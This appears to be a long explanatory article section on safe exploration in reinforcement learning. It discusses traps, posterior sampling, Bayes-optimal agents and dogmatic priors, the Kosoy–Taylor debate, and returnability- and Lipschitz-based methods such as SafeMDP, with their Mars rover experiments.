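Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't instead recommend Bayes-optimal agents, which maximize expected value under a prior and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The author replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal, we can predict little about how much it will explore. Such an agent balances learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to balance them well.

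Another reader objected that the proof includes universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can find good policies without exhaustive exploration. The author answered that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That answer leaves part of the objection standing, and in effect concedes it. A researcher who wonders whether a new chemical is explosive does face that choice, but the theorem's guarantee of infinitely many tries depends on the far-fetched environments as well as the realistic ones.

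A reviewer of the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter* argued that some exploration is meaningfully safe. Someone trying a new dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is confident that it won't poison them. An agent with a good model could similarly explore only where it expects no permanent harm. The thread contains no argued reply. The suggestion seems sound, but the agent needs a model it can trust to predict permanent harm in places it hasn't been. An agent that rules out no computable environment never has grounds for that trust.

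When another reader asked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful, the author admitted having no really good answer and pointed to the paper's result about mentors.

### Why does posterior sampling walk into traps?

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is a popular way for an agent with a prior to explore. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends, then updates its beliefs.

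Suppose an agent in the hall believes that the room is lethal with probability 99% and safe with probability 1%. An agent maximizing expected reward would stay in the hall, because staying is worth 0.5 per step and opening the door only 0.01. The posterior sampler also stays whenever it draws the lethal world. But each draw has a 1% chance of being the safe world, where the best policy is to open the door. These odds don't change while the agent stays in the hall, so after 500 draws there is a more than 99% chance that it has opened the door, even though the agent was almost certain from the start that doing so would be fatal.

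The usual proof that posterior sampling works shows why resets matter. Osband and Van Roy explain that, given the trace so far, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one. The best achievable reward is therefore the same on average in both. In this example, both averages are 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 per step. The only remaining regret is the difference between the reward the chosen policy would earn in the sampled environment and the reward the agent actually received.

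The agent can observe this difference. If it enters the lethal room expecting a reward of 1 per step and receives 0, it learns at once that it drew the wrong world, but it can use that knowledge only if the environment resets.

The proof also requires that the length of an episode not depend on what happens in it. Osband and Van Roy found that an earlier proof for posterior sampling without resets had overlooked this, and they constructed a counterexample with one state and one action. The reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability, and an episode ends when a reward of 1 arrives or after 1,000 steps. An agent that wrongly expects 1 is wrong for 1,000 steps, while one that wrongly expects 0 is wrong for only one step, so the two errors no longer cancel out even though they are equally likely. A trap creates the same imbalance, because an agent that wrongly draws the safe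 world loses the rest of its run, while one that wrongly draws the lethal world loses only one episode in the hall.

Later proofs replace resets with restrictions on the environment. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives near-optimal regret bounds without episodes, but only for communicating MDPs.

Leike and colleagues analyze posterior sampling in much more general environments, including ones with traps. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value from its current position goes to zero. To bound regret from the first step, they also assume *recoverability*, which means that the loss from following the worst possible policy before switching to the best one must shrink as the switch comes later. They call this assumption unavoidable. They also advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because it gives an agent no reason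 to avoid traps and even makes it explore them for hidden treasure.

In one of their examples, the sampler makes repeated attempts, much like the agent at the lever. In the true environment, a detour never leads to a better reward. In each of infinitely many alternatives, a path to a better reward opens at the end of the detour after some particular step. A failed detour at step 1,000 rules out every alternative in which the path would already have opened, but none in which it opens later. The agent therefore always has some chance of drawing one of these remaining alternatives, and it takes the detour infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, each failure loses at least 0.045 in value. If every detour also carried a fixed chance of death, however small, the agent would eventually die on one.

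## Does a prior over environments solve the problem?

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected value under a *prior*, its starting probabilities for the environments, so it never has to try an action that looks too risky. How well this works depends on the prior, and in the hall the decision depends only on the prior.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the lethal world. Compared with staying, opening the door gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Opening is better when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently when

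p < G/(G + L)

In the hall, G and L are both 0.5 per step, so the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1%. (The agent that minimizes its worst-case regret opens the door with this same probability, while the Bayesian agent compares the fraction with its belief.)

Time in the hall doesn't change p, because every trace there has the same probability in both worlds. An agent that starts at 49% opens the door at step 1, while one that starts at 51% is still at 51% after a million steps and remains in the hall.

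The lamp beside the door changes this, because each look in the safe world lowers the logarithm of the odds of the lethal world by 0.0204 on average. If the loss is 99 times the gain, an agent that starts at even odds needs about 225 looks to reach the 1% threshold. An agent whose starting odds are a hundred times worse needs about twice as many. A bad prior therefore delays the agent when there is evidence, but without evidence the agent never revises its prior.

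As in the two identical halls, the agent's expected regret is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G. With p at 1%, this is 0.005 per step, far below the minimax regret of 0.25. But it is an average over the agent's own beliefs, and if the room is lethal, the agent loses 0.5 per step, however small p was.

### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that explores early and later stops for good. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% prior probability to the lever never giving a reward of 1. It divides the other 50% among the possible starting steps, with probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) for step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

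Never pulling the lever is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent instead pulls it at step 0, keeps pulling if it pays, and otherwise takes action 0 forever. This is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore.

Now suppose the agent pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The remaining starting steps had a total prior probability of 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the agent now believes with probability 102/103 that the lever will never pay. One more pull, however long the agent waits before making it, is worth at most

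102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never pulls again. Taking action 0 tells it nothing about the lever, so its belief stays at 102/103 forever.

The agent could stop much sooner. A failed pull loses 0.05 in value and a successful one gains 0.5, so another pull can be worthwhile only if the lever has more than a 1 in 11 chance of ever succeeding. After a failure at step k, that chance is 1/(k + 3), so a failure at step 8 or later is enough to end exploration.

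If the lever does start giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have for the rest of its life. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable given what happens to agents that are. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

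The lever in this example is harmless. If a failed pull were fatal, with a reward of 0 from then on, the same prior would keep the agent from ever pulling it. A pull at step 0 would be worth only 0.25. The chance that the lever already works rises as the agent waits, to about 49.5% at step 100, but it never reaches 50%, so a pull would never be worth as much as action 0.

A small change to the prior reverses this. Suppose the agent gives the lever a 52% chance of eventually giving a reward instead of 50%, and scales up the probability of each starting step to match. From step 25 on, the chance that the lever already works is above 50%. The agent will then pull it sooner or later, with nearly an even chance of dying. Nothing it observed while waiting could have shown which prior was better.

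### Fears that the agent never tests

A prior can also make the agent too cautious, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never learn otherwise. The hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses doesn't remove it. The agent also has no reason to suspect an error, because it correctly forecasts the results of its actual behaviour.

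How far this can go is the subject of a theorem by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability. They show that a suitable prior of this kind can make AIXI follow almost any policy:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always stay in the hall", and a small number ε.
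2. Take any ordinary prior over all computable environments, and let ξ be the average of those environments under it.
3. Define an environment ν that gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 forever.
4. Make a new prior that gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and shares the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among the environments as before.

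While the agent follows π, every trace has the same probability in ν and in ξ, so the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 per step in ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So whenever following π is worth more than ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that opening the door leads to hell. It values opening at less than 0.01 and staying at 0.5, so it stays.

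Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It still gives every computable environment positive probability, so the agent has ruled none of them out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the average ξ. There, each environment gets a hellish twin, and most of the original environment's probability moves to the twin.

The copying in step 3 is essential. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to a simpler example in which hell predicts unusual rewards, because the agent would soon notice that it wasn't receiving them. In the reader's own version, hell copies the normal rewards and observations, and the agent keeps printing "I am stupid" for a very long time.

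Dogmatic agents can perform worse than chance. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI averages 1/3 per step, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin averages 1/2. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a prior under which only that policy is optimal.

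The prior no longer keeps the agent following π if π's expected value falls below ε, because the agent then has little to lose by deviating. It also can't keep an agent on π if the agent cares only about the next reward, since the threat of staying in hell forever doesn't deter it.

Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory way to exclude their priors, though they call them unnatural and one could object that nobody would choose them. A common rule gives lower probability to environments whose shortest programs are longer, so the prior depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for passive prediction, where a different language adds at most a constant number of errors, but changing the language can give an agent that acts a dogmatic prior.

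Requiring that each language be able to run the other's programs after a short translation would not rule out the dogmatic language. Running the ordinary language's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translation mainly has to describe π, ε and the ordinary language, and a policy π such as "never open the door" has a short description. The test also requires a reference language, and choosing one raises the same question again.

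Forced exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior, as it does in BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the door really is lethal, the dogmatic agent is right to stay in the hall and BayesExp is wrong to open the door, and the two agents could have had the same trace up to that moment.

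### Which priors can an agent learn?

Dogmatic priors cause harm in classes of environments that contain traps. In other classes, the prior matters much less in the long run. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why using *Bayesian regret*, the agent's regret averaged over all environments, weighted by prior probability. A prior is *learnable* if some way of acting brings the Bayesian regret per step to zero as the horizon grows.

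Suppose a class of environments is countable and the prior gives each one a positive probability. If some agent learns the class, its Bayesian regret per step goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest Bayesian regret, so its Bayesian regret per step goes to zero too. In an environment with prior probability w, its regret per step is at most its Bayesian regret per step divided by w. For example, if w is 1 in 1,000 and the Bayesian regret is 0.00001 per step, the regret in that environment is at most 0.01 per step. Since w is fixed, this bound also goes to zero. So the Bayes-optimal agent learns every countable class that any agent could learn, as long as its prior gives every environment in the class a positive probability.

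This reasoning does not help in the two-door worlds. The Bayesian regret per step is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G however long the run is, so the prior is unlearnable unless p is 0 or 1. Kosoy notes that a prior containing traps is unlearnable in general.

Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can first study the danger safely, as it can in the hall with the lamp. In a run of a million steps, 540 looks lose at most 270 units of reward, or 0.00027 per step. They leave about a 1% chance of either mistake, which adds an expected loss of 0.005 per step. Longer runs leave time for more looks, so both losses per step shrink to zero, even though one of the two rooms is still a trap.

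Kosoy has proposed a general procedure for such cases, the "expanding safety envelope". Each environment in the prior comes with a list of safe actions for each state. Safe actions cause no long-term loss, and the list always includes an optimal action. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every environment it still considers possible. As its observations rule out environments, the set of actions that are safe in all the remaining ones grows.

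Suppose the hall has a window through which the agent can see whether the door has a handle on the inside. Looking is safe in both worlds, and if the agent sees a handle, the only world left is the one where opening the door is safe. The good room might have its own window onto a second door, and so on. Without a window, staying is the only action that is safe in both worlds, so the procedure gets stuck immediately. Given an explicit list of environments, a program can work out fairly quickly whether the procedure will get stuck.

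The principle behind the procedure, according to Kosoy, is to be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss. The procedure might also help with what Kosoy calls "quasi-traps", where mistakes are serious but reversible. For example, a room that takes 1,000 steps to leave ruins the guarantees that depend on an environment's diameter, even if a sensible agent would never enter it. Kosoy hopes that safe study would give better bounds in such cases but hasn't proved any.

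### How hard is it to find the best policy?

Even with a good prior, an agent may not be able to compute which actions are best under it. To plan perfectly, it has to consider how each possible observation would change its beliefs and, through them, its later actions. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences of actions and observations.

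*Learning is planning* (2012) distinguishes three standards. The first, exact Bayes-optimal behaviour, is impossible to compute efficiently in general. The second, choosing at every step an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, is easier but still intractable. The third is to meet that margin on all but a polynomial number of steps, which an agent can do efficiently in many situations. This is useful in a casino, where the agent can absorb a few thousand bad moves, but in an environment with traps, the agent may take a lethal action on one of the excepted steps.

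Kosoy asked whether an efficient algorithm, given an explicit list of environments, could approach Bayes-optimality as the horizon grows. Posterior sampling does this if there are no traps, but with traps the problem is NP-hard even if every environment is deterministic. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

An example with a row of switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent walks past the switches once, setting each one up or down as it goes. There are N equally likely worlds, each with a different rule, such as "switch 1 up, or switch 4 down, or switch 7 up". As soon as a setting satisfies the rule, the agent moves to a room that gives a reward of 1 forever. If the agent passes the last switch without satisfying the rule, it falls into a trap.

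Until the agent leaves the row, it sees only that it hasn't left yet, so it might as well plan the whole sequence of settings in advance. Its chance of survival is then the share of the N rules that the sequence satisfies. It can be sure of surviving only if some sequence satisfies all N rules, and determining whether one exists is the *satisfiability* problem, the first problem proved NP-complete. For 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences.

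If no sequence satisfies every rule, the best chance of survival is at most 1 − 1/N. So an algorithm that could always calculate the best chance with an error well below 1/N would solve satisfiability. The answer Kosoy received gives a limit of the same form, with N as the number of environments.

Checking whether a prior is learnable is also NP-hard, as the switches example shows. In any single world, an agent that knew the rule would survive and earn 1 per step, so the regret per step goes to zero in all N worlds only if one sequence satisfies all N rules. Working out whether an agent can study its surroundings without ever risking a trap may therefore be as hard as finding the best policy.

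### What if a coin decides?

Whether a prior contains a trap depends partly on how we divide the uncertainty. Suppose an agent in the hall gives each of the two door worlds a probability of 50%. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn 1 per step in one and 0.5 in the other, an average of 0.75. The uncertain agent averages 0.5 whatever it does, so its Bayesian regret is 0.25 per step.

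We can also describe the same situation as one world in which a fair coin decides, when the door opens, what is behind it. Every trace has the same probability as before under every policy. But the best policy for this world also earns 0.5 per step on average, so the regret is 0 whether the agent opens the door or stays.

Kosoy, who makes this point with a similar example, describes a trap, to a first approximation, as an action that loses long-term value in expectation. By this definition the world with the coin has no trap, because opening the door and staying have the same expected value. An agent that opens the door still has an even chance of entering the dead room and never leaving. The trap disappears because the agent is now compared with one that knows only the odds, instead of one that knows what is behind the door.

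Kosoy later made use of this freedom. Bayesian regret is the average of the best value achievable in each environment, minus the agent's average value across them. Redividing the uncertainty between the prior and the environments changes the first quantity but not the second. For example, add two levers to the hall, one giving a reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and suppose the agent doesn't know which is which. Together with the two kinds of room, this makes four equally likely worlds, and the prior over them is unlearnable because of the door. If we instead treat the kind of room as a coin flip within each world, only two worlds remain, and they differ only in which lever is better. The agent can learn this safely, and its regret goes to zero while it stays in the hall and pulls the better lever.

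We can therefore measure how quickly an agent learns what it can learn, without penalizing it for the door. But the new division doesn't help us estimate how likely the agent is to survive.

### Expected utility or a guarantee?

In the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, Kosoy and the researcher Jessica Taylor argued about how a theory of learning should handle traps. Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. If the agent doesn't choose within a minute, it goes to hell automatically. This is the exchanged-action pair with a deadline, so no learnable class can contain both versions of the panel. Kosoy asked what assumption should rule one of them out.

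Taylor answered that neither should be dropped, and that the agent should instead give up asymptotic optimality and maximize expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. Such an agent presses one of the buttons. Taylor thought that asymptotic guarantees suit limited optimization problems but not steering a civilization, and doubted that anything with such a guarantee could be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid very bad outcomes. For example, an agent that explored by posterior sampling and gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period.

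Kosoy had two objections to relying on expected utility alone. First, approaching Bayes-optimality appeared computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes. Second, a Bayes-optimal agent does well only on average over the worlds in its prior, while what we call intelligence succeeds in the actual world. Paranoid agents with simple priors can do very badly in particular worlds. Kosoy argued that some optimism seems to be part of rationality and has a good record. Scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

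That record is real evidence, but only about experiments like the ones in it.

Taylor replied that an animal's good prior is no coincidence, because evolution tried many priors and kept those that worked. But Taylor also accepted that this leaves something unexplained, because evolution could only find a simple prior that works well in our universe if one exists, and Bayesian theory doesn't prove that one does.

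Kosoy and Taylor also disagreed about how people have avoided disaster so far. Kosoy suggested that the human environment is fairly forgiving because one person or a small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap. History therefore resembles a series of learning episodes, one per life. Taylor pointed to the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals and to nuclear deterrence as cases where people avoided a trap by thinking ahead. Most species have also died out, so survival by trial and error isn't reassuring. Kosoy answered that "learning" here includes such thinking, and that the open question is which environments let an agent acquire the knowledge in time.

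Kosoy's suggested condition was exploration in layers. A first, weak policy A₀ falls into traps at a small rate ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ far below 1. For example, a one-in-a-million risk per step over 10,000 steps gives about a 1% chance of disaster. A more powerful policy A₁ then takes over, and it also has a low rate of falling into traps because of what A₀ observed. A₂ follows, and so on. This works only if evidence about each new danger is available in an earlier layer. The plain hall doesn't meet the condition, because staying there reveals nothing about the room.

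Taylor found this line of research interesting but expected that our world doesn't satisfy the condition, so would not trust an algorithm that needs it. Kosoy also raised the difficulty that assuming knowledge always comes before the danger may only amount to assuming that the prior is learnable.

Kosoy then tried to build optimism into the prior. The proposal multiplies each environment's original probability by e^(−β × regret), where regret is that of the agent's own policy in that environment and β sets the strength of the optimism. The policy also depends on the new probabilities, so the two have to be consistent. Taylor called this a hack because it assumes that the world is benign in some general, magical way, when the agent should expect it to be benign in specific ways that the agent understands.

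The door example supports Taylor's complaint. Suppose the lethal world starts at 60% and β is 2, so that a regret of 0.5 multiplies a world's probability by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. (This leaves out the random errors that Kosoy's formula also allows for.) If the agent opens the door, it has regret in the lethal world, so that world's probability falls to about 36% and opening is the best policy. If the agent stays, it has regret in the safe world, so the lethal world's probability rises to about 80% and staying is the best policy. Both answers are self-consistent, and the formula alone doesn't determine which one to use. Kosoy's suggestion of keeping only the solutions that can't be improved for every party might narrow the choice in some cases.

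Taylor listed specific features of our universe that make many traps avoidable, rather than relying on general optimism. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally. Most effects of an action stay near it and dissipate, for example into heat. Where a small change does have large, predictable effects, as in a computer, somebody has usually built the system and keeps it running, so it is possible to find out how it works. Small things can also serve as models of large ones, as a city can for a nation.

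Kosoy found these principles reasonable and restated several of them as one condition, that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as long as nobody pushes it too hard in one direction. Actual physics isn't reversible, but life can repair a great deal while the sun supplies energy. The condition is least reliable for a powerful agent, which can push hardest.

Kosoy also suggested assuming that the laws of the environment are *analytic functions*, smooth functions whose values in any small region determine them everywhere. This would rule out the lethal copies from the impossibility proof, because a copy that behaves normally for 1,000 steps and then kills the agent relies on an "if" clause, which an analytic function can't contain. In practice, an agent would still have to measure the small region extremely precisely, because two analytic functions can be almost equal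 there and very different elsewhere.

Taylor and Kosoy could agree about which button to press and still disagree about whether a prior solves the problem. Once an agent has a prior, it can choose an action by maximizing expected utility. But if the prior came from a designer who has never seen what is behind the door, expected utility theory gives no reason to trust that choice. Kosoy wanted a theory that could give such a reason.

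### Metacognitive agents and sets of priors

Kosoy later sketched a *metacognitive* agent, which studies its own prior. If the prior is a short list of environments, the agent can easily calculate what the prior predicts after any trace, but it can't calculate the best policy. It therefore runs its predictions as a simulation and looks for simpler patterns in them, such as a rule that marks certain actions as safe. Falling into traps during this search is harmless because the traps are simulated. The agent then uses the patterns to choose its real actions.

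In the row-of-switches example, such an agent might discover that 900 of the 1,000 possible rules include "switch 3 up". By setting that switch up, it survives in at least 90% of the worlds without solving the whole puzzle. It repeats the search as its real trace grows, so it can use a new pattern as soon as the evidence supports one. Kosoy calls this guarantee "opportunistic".

Simulating the prior addresses the difficulty of the calculation and can also help an agent notice safe ways to learn, but it doesn't add evidence to the prior. An agent that gives the lethal room a probability of 50% will find the room lethal in half of its simulations. The proposal is also only a sketch of a simplified model. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an update of the 2018 agenda, reports that the field still has more open problems ready for work than researchers to work on them.

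The agent's prior may also leave out the true environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example without any traps. An agent can take a good action or a slightly worse one, and neither affects what it observes. But its observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking the worse action until a certain step. When that step comes, the promise turns out to be false, and a new message follows with an apology and another promise. Under some priors, the Bayes-optimal agent believes every promise and takes the worse action for much of its life, because its prior includes worlds in which one of the promises is true but not the world in which they are all false.

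*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Kosoy helped develop, addresses this problem. The agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges a policy by its worst case within a set. The true environment only has to fit one of the sets, so the agent doesn't need an exact model of it.

According to the same post, neither infra-Bayesianism, which its author was studying, nor the classical theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps. Working with sets doesn't solve the problem in the hall. If one set contains both door worlds, the agent again maximizes its worst-case reward and stays in the hall forever. If the worlds are in separate sets, the agent again needs a probability for each, and its time in the hall gives it no evidence for choosing these probabilities.

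## Which assumptions let an agent explore without a teacher?

Taylor wanted to rely on specific facts about the world instead of general optimism, and most research on safe exploration does the same. A method makes a specific assumption, such as that the ground never steepens suddenly, which rules out some of the lethal copies before the agent takes its first step. The agent can then explore alone, but its safety depends on the assumption being true.

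### Staying where there is probably a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only if it keeps a good enough chance of getting home, much as skiers avoid a valley with no lift out. We can call this rule *returnability*. The agent has a home state and a belief, which gives a probability to each possible environment. A policy is *δ-safe* if an agent that follows it until recalled at a random moment can then get home with a probability of at least δ, averaged over the environments in its belief. At each step, the agent updates its belief, looks for the δ-safe policy with the most expected reward and new information, takes one action and repeats the process.

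The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across the agent's whole belief. It would not be enough for a way home to exist in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and one leading over a drop, and the agent gives even odds to the two arrangements. A way home exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which exit to take, so its chance of getting home is 50%.

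Averaging the environments first is also a mistake. Suppose the room's only exit either always opens or never does, with even odds. The chance that an agent that keeps trying will get out is again 50%. But in the average of the two environments, the exit opens on half of all attempts, so the agent seems certain to get out. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough either, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often.

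Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the averaged environment but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. For the exit that either always or never opens, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt, where p is the probability that it opens. The agent needs 1/p attempts on average in the averaged environment, so the penalties add up to 2(1 − p) and the calculated chance of getting home is 1 − 2(1 − p). If p is 0.99, this gives 0.98. The actual risk of getting stuck is 1 − p, so the agent counts it double, which makes it explore less but keeps it within the limit.

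Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy:

| Required chance of return, δ | Uncertainty removed |
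|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no required chance of return learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. When the required chance, δ, was 1, the rover could not explore at all. Requiring a 98% chance of return in the averaged environment, without the penalties, worked as badly as having no requirement.

The lethal copy of the hall is still possible under this method, but it has to be improbable. With δ at 0.98, an agent in the hall opens the door if it assigns a probability of about 1% or less to the door being one-way, and nothing it sees in the hall changes that probability. If the door is one-way, the agent is trapped even though it followed its rule. The guarantee is an average over the agent's belief, so it has the difficulties of relying on a prior.

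According to Moldovan and Abbeel, exploration is possible only if the agent's beliefs about different places are linked, so that it can learn about an action before trying it. For example, a rover can measure heights at a distance and use them to estimate whether it could climb back out of a place before entering it. If the agent's beliefs about each action were independent, it could learn about an action only by taking it.

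Returnability also differs from safety. It forbids the agent from moving permanently to a room that gives full reward forever, even though such a room is not a trap, and it allows any amount of damage as long as the agent can still return.

### Certifying the neighbourhood

On a hillside, the ground one step away is usually about as steep as the ground underfoot. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, build an algorithm called SafeMDP on this kind of regularity. The agent knows where each action leads, but each state also has an unknown *safety value*, which must never fall below a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value where it stands. It also needs two pieces of prior knowledge: a set of starting states that are certainly safe, and a number L, the most by which the safety value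 can change per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call a function with such a limit *Lipschitz continuous*.)

From its measurements, the agent calculates a lower estimate l for each state it knows, using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every state an estimate and a margin of error. It can then certify any state at distance d for which

l − L × d ≥ h

Suppose the lower estimate of the safety value at the agent's starting point is 1.0, the threshold is 0.2, and the value changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The value can fall by 0.8 before it reaches the threshold, which takes a distance of at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Everything within a radius of 1.6 is therefore safe, even though the agent has visited only its starting point.

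The agent can now walk to a point 1.5 units away and measure again. If the lower estimate there is 0.8, the agent certifies another 1.2 units, which extends its safe region to 2.7. If the estimate is 0.3, it certifies only 0.2 more units. The steps shrink as the agent approaches danger, and it stops before reaching it.

Before entering a certified state, the agent also checks that it can reach the state by a safe move and get back through certified states. It visits the state it is least sure about among those whose measurement might enlarge the safe region. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found everything that any algorithm could safely reach from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy.

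The assumption excludes lethal copies by letting the safety value fall by at most 0.5 per unit. If a copy is harmless until the agent enters one particular state, its safety value must drop suddenly there. Within the radius of 1.6, any drop below the threshold would be steeper than this limit, so the assumption rules it out. Farther away, such copies are still possible, so the agent stays out until it has measured more.

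Suppose the agent's possible positions are 0.1 apart on a line, and all have a true safety value of 1.0 except the one at distance 1.0, which is a narrow cliff inside the radius with a value of −5. The agent hasn't taken any measurements there, so the measurements it has are equally probable with or without the cliff. Its lower estimate is still 1.0 and its radius is still 1.6. It calculates that the position at distance 1.0 has a safety value of at least 0.5, so it walks there and falls.

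This case doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates the theorem's assumption. The safety value drops by 6 over a distance of 0.1, which is 60 per unit and 120 times the assumed limit. But the agent had no way of knowing this. Turchetta and colleagues say that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety value, and give a discontinuous safety value as their example.

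A correct limit can also leave the agent unable to move. Suppose safe states have a safety value of 1, lethal states have a value of 0, and neighbouring states are 1 unit apart. If a safe state lies next to a lethal one, the true L is at least 1. With the threshold at 0.2, the agent can certify a radius of at most 0.8, which doesn't reach any neighbour. The method needs danger to increase measurably as the agent approaches, as it often does on slopes, so it can't help with a door that looks the same in the safe world and the lethal one.

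Turchetta and colleagues also tried their method, SafeMDP, on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck quickly. One that ignored steepness crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random.

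This is good evidence that both requirements matter, but it doesn't test the theorem. In the experiment, the rover used the Gaussian process's margins, not the limit L, to decide what was safe, and the researchers had to tune the model's settings to get safe and useful exploration. The margins were also narrower than the theorem requires. They were set to make each step safe separately, as Turchetta and colleagues say Moldovan and Abbeel's were, and the risks from each step add up over many steps.

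Many later papers keep the same two assumptions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts the agent in a known safe set and compares this to the safe starting points of earlier methods. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) assumes a limit on how fast safety can change, and uses it to enlarge the safe region when actions have random results. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) confines the agent to certified states and proves that exploration ends after a bounded number of moves. The policy the agent then follows is near-optimal only compared with the best policy restricted to the safe space. An agent that never finds a way past a dangerous strip can therefore meet the guarantee and still miss most of the available reward.

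*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) combines an initial set of safe states with returnability. Its proof shows by induction that the agent can return to this initial set from each state it adds to the safe set.

### When the agent must learn the dynamics too

SafeMDP needs a correct map of where each action leads. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* drops this requirement and studies how far an agent can get with only a rough idea of where its actions lead. The environment is deterministic, and the agent knows which states are forbidden.

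The paper represents the agent's knowledge with an *uncertain model*, which lists every next state the agent considers possible for each state and action. The model is *well-calibrated* if the true next state is always on the list. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that contains no forbidden states and includes at least one action for every state its pairs might lead to. An agent that starts in a feasible zone and takes only the actions in it can therefore continue forever without entering a forbidden state, whichever of the listed possibilities is true.

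The two objects depend on each other. Shorter lists mean that more actions are certainly safe, so the zone grows, and a larger zone gives the agent more places to collect data, which shortens the lists. The algorithm, *safe equilibrium exploration* (SEE), alternates between them:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore the zone completely and replace each list inside it with the one true next state.
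3. Outside the zone, delete every next state that would require the environment to change too abruptly.
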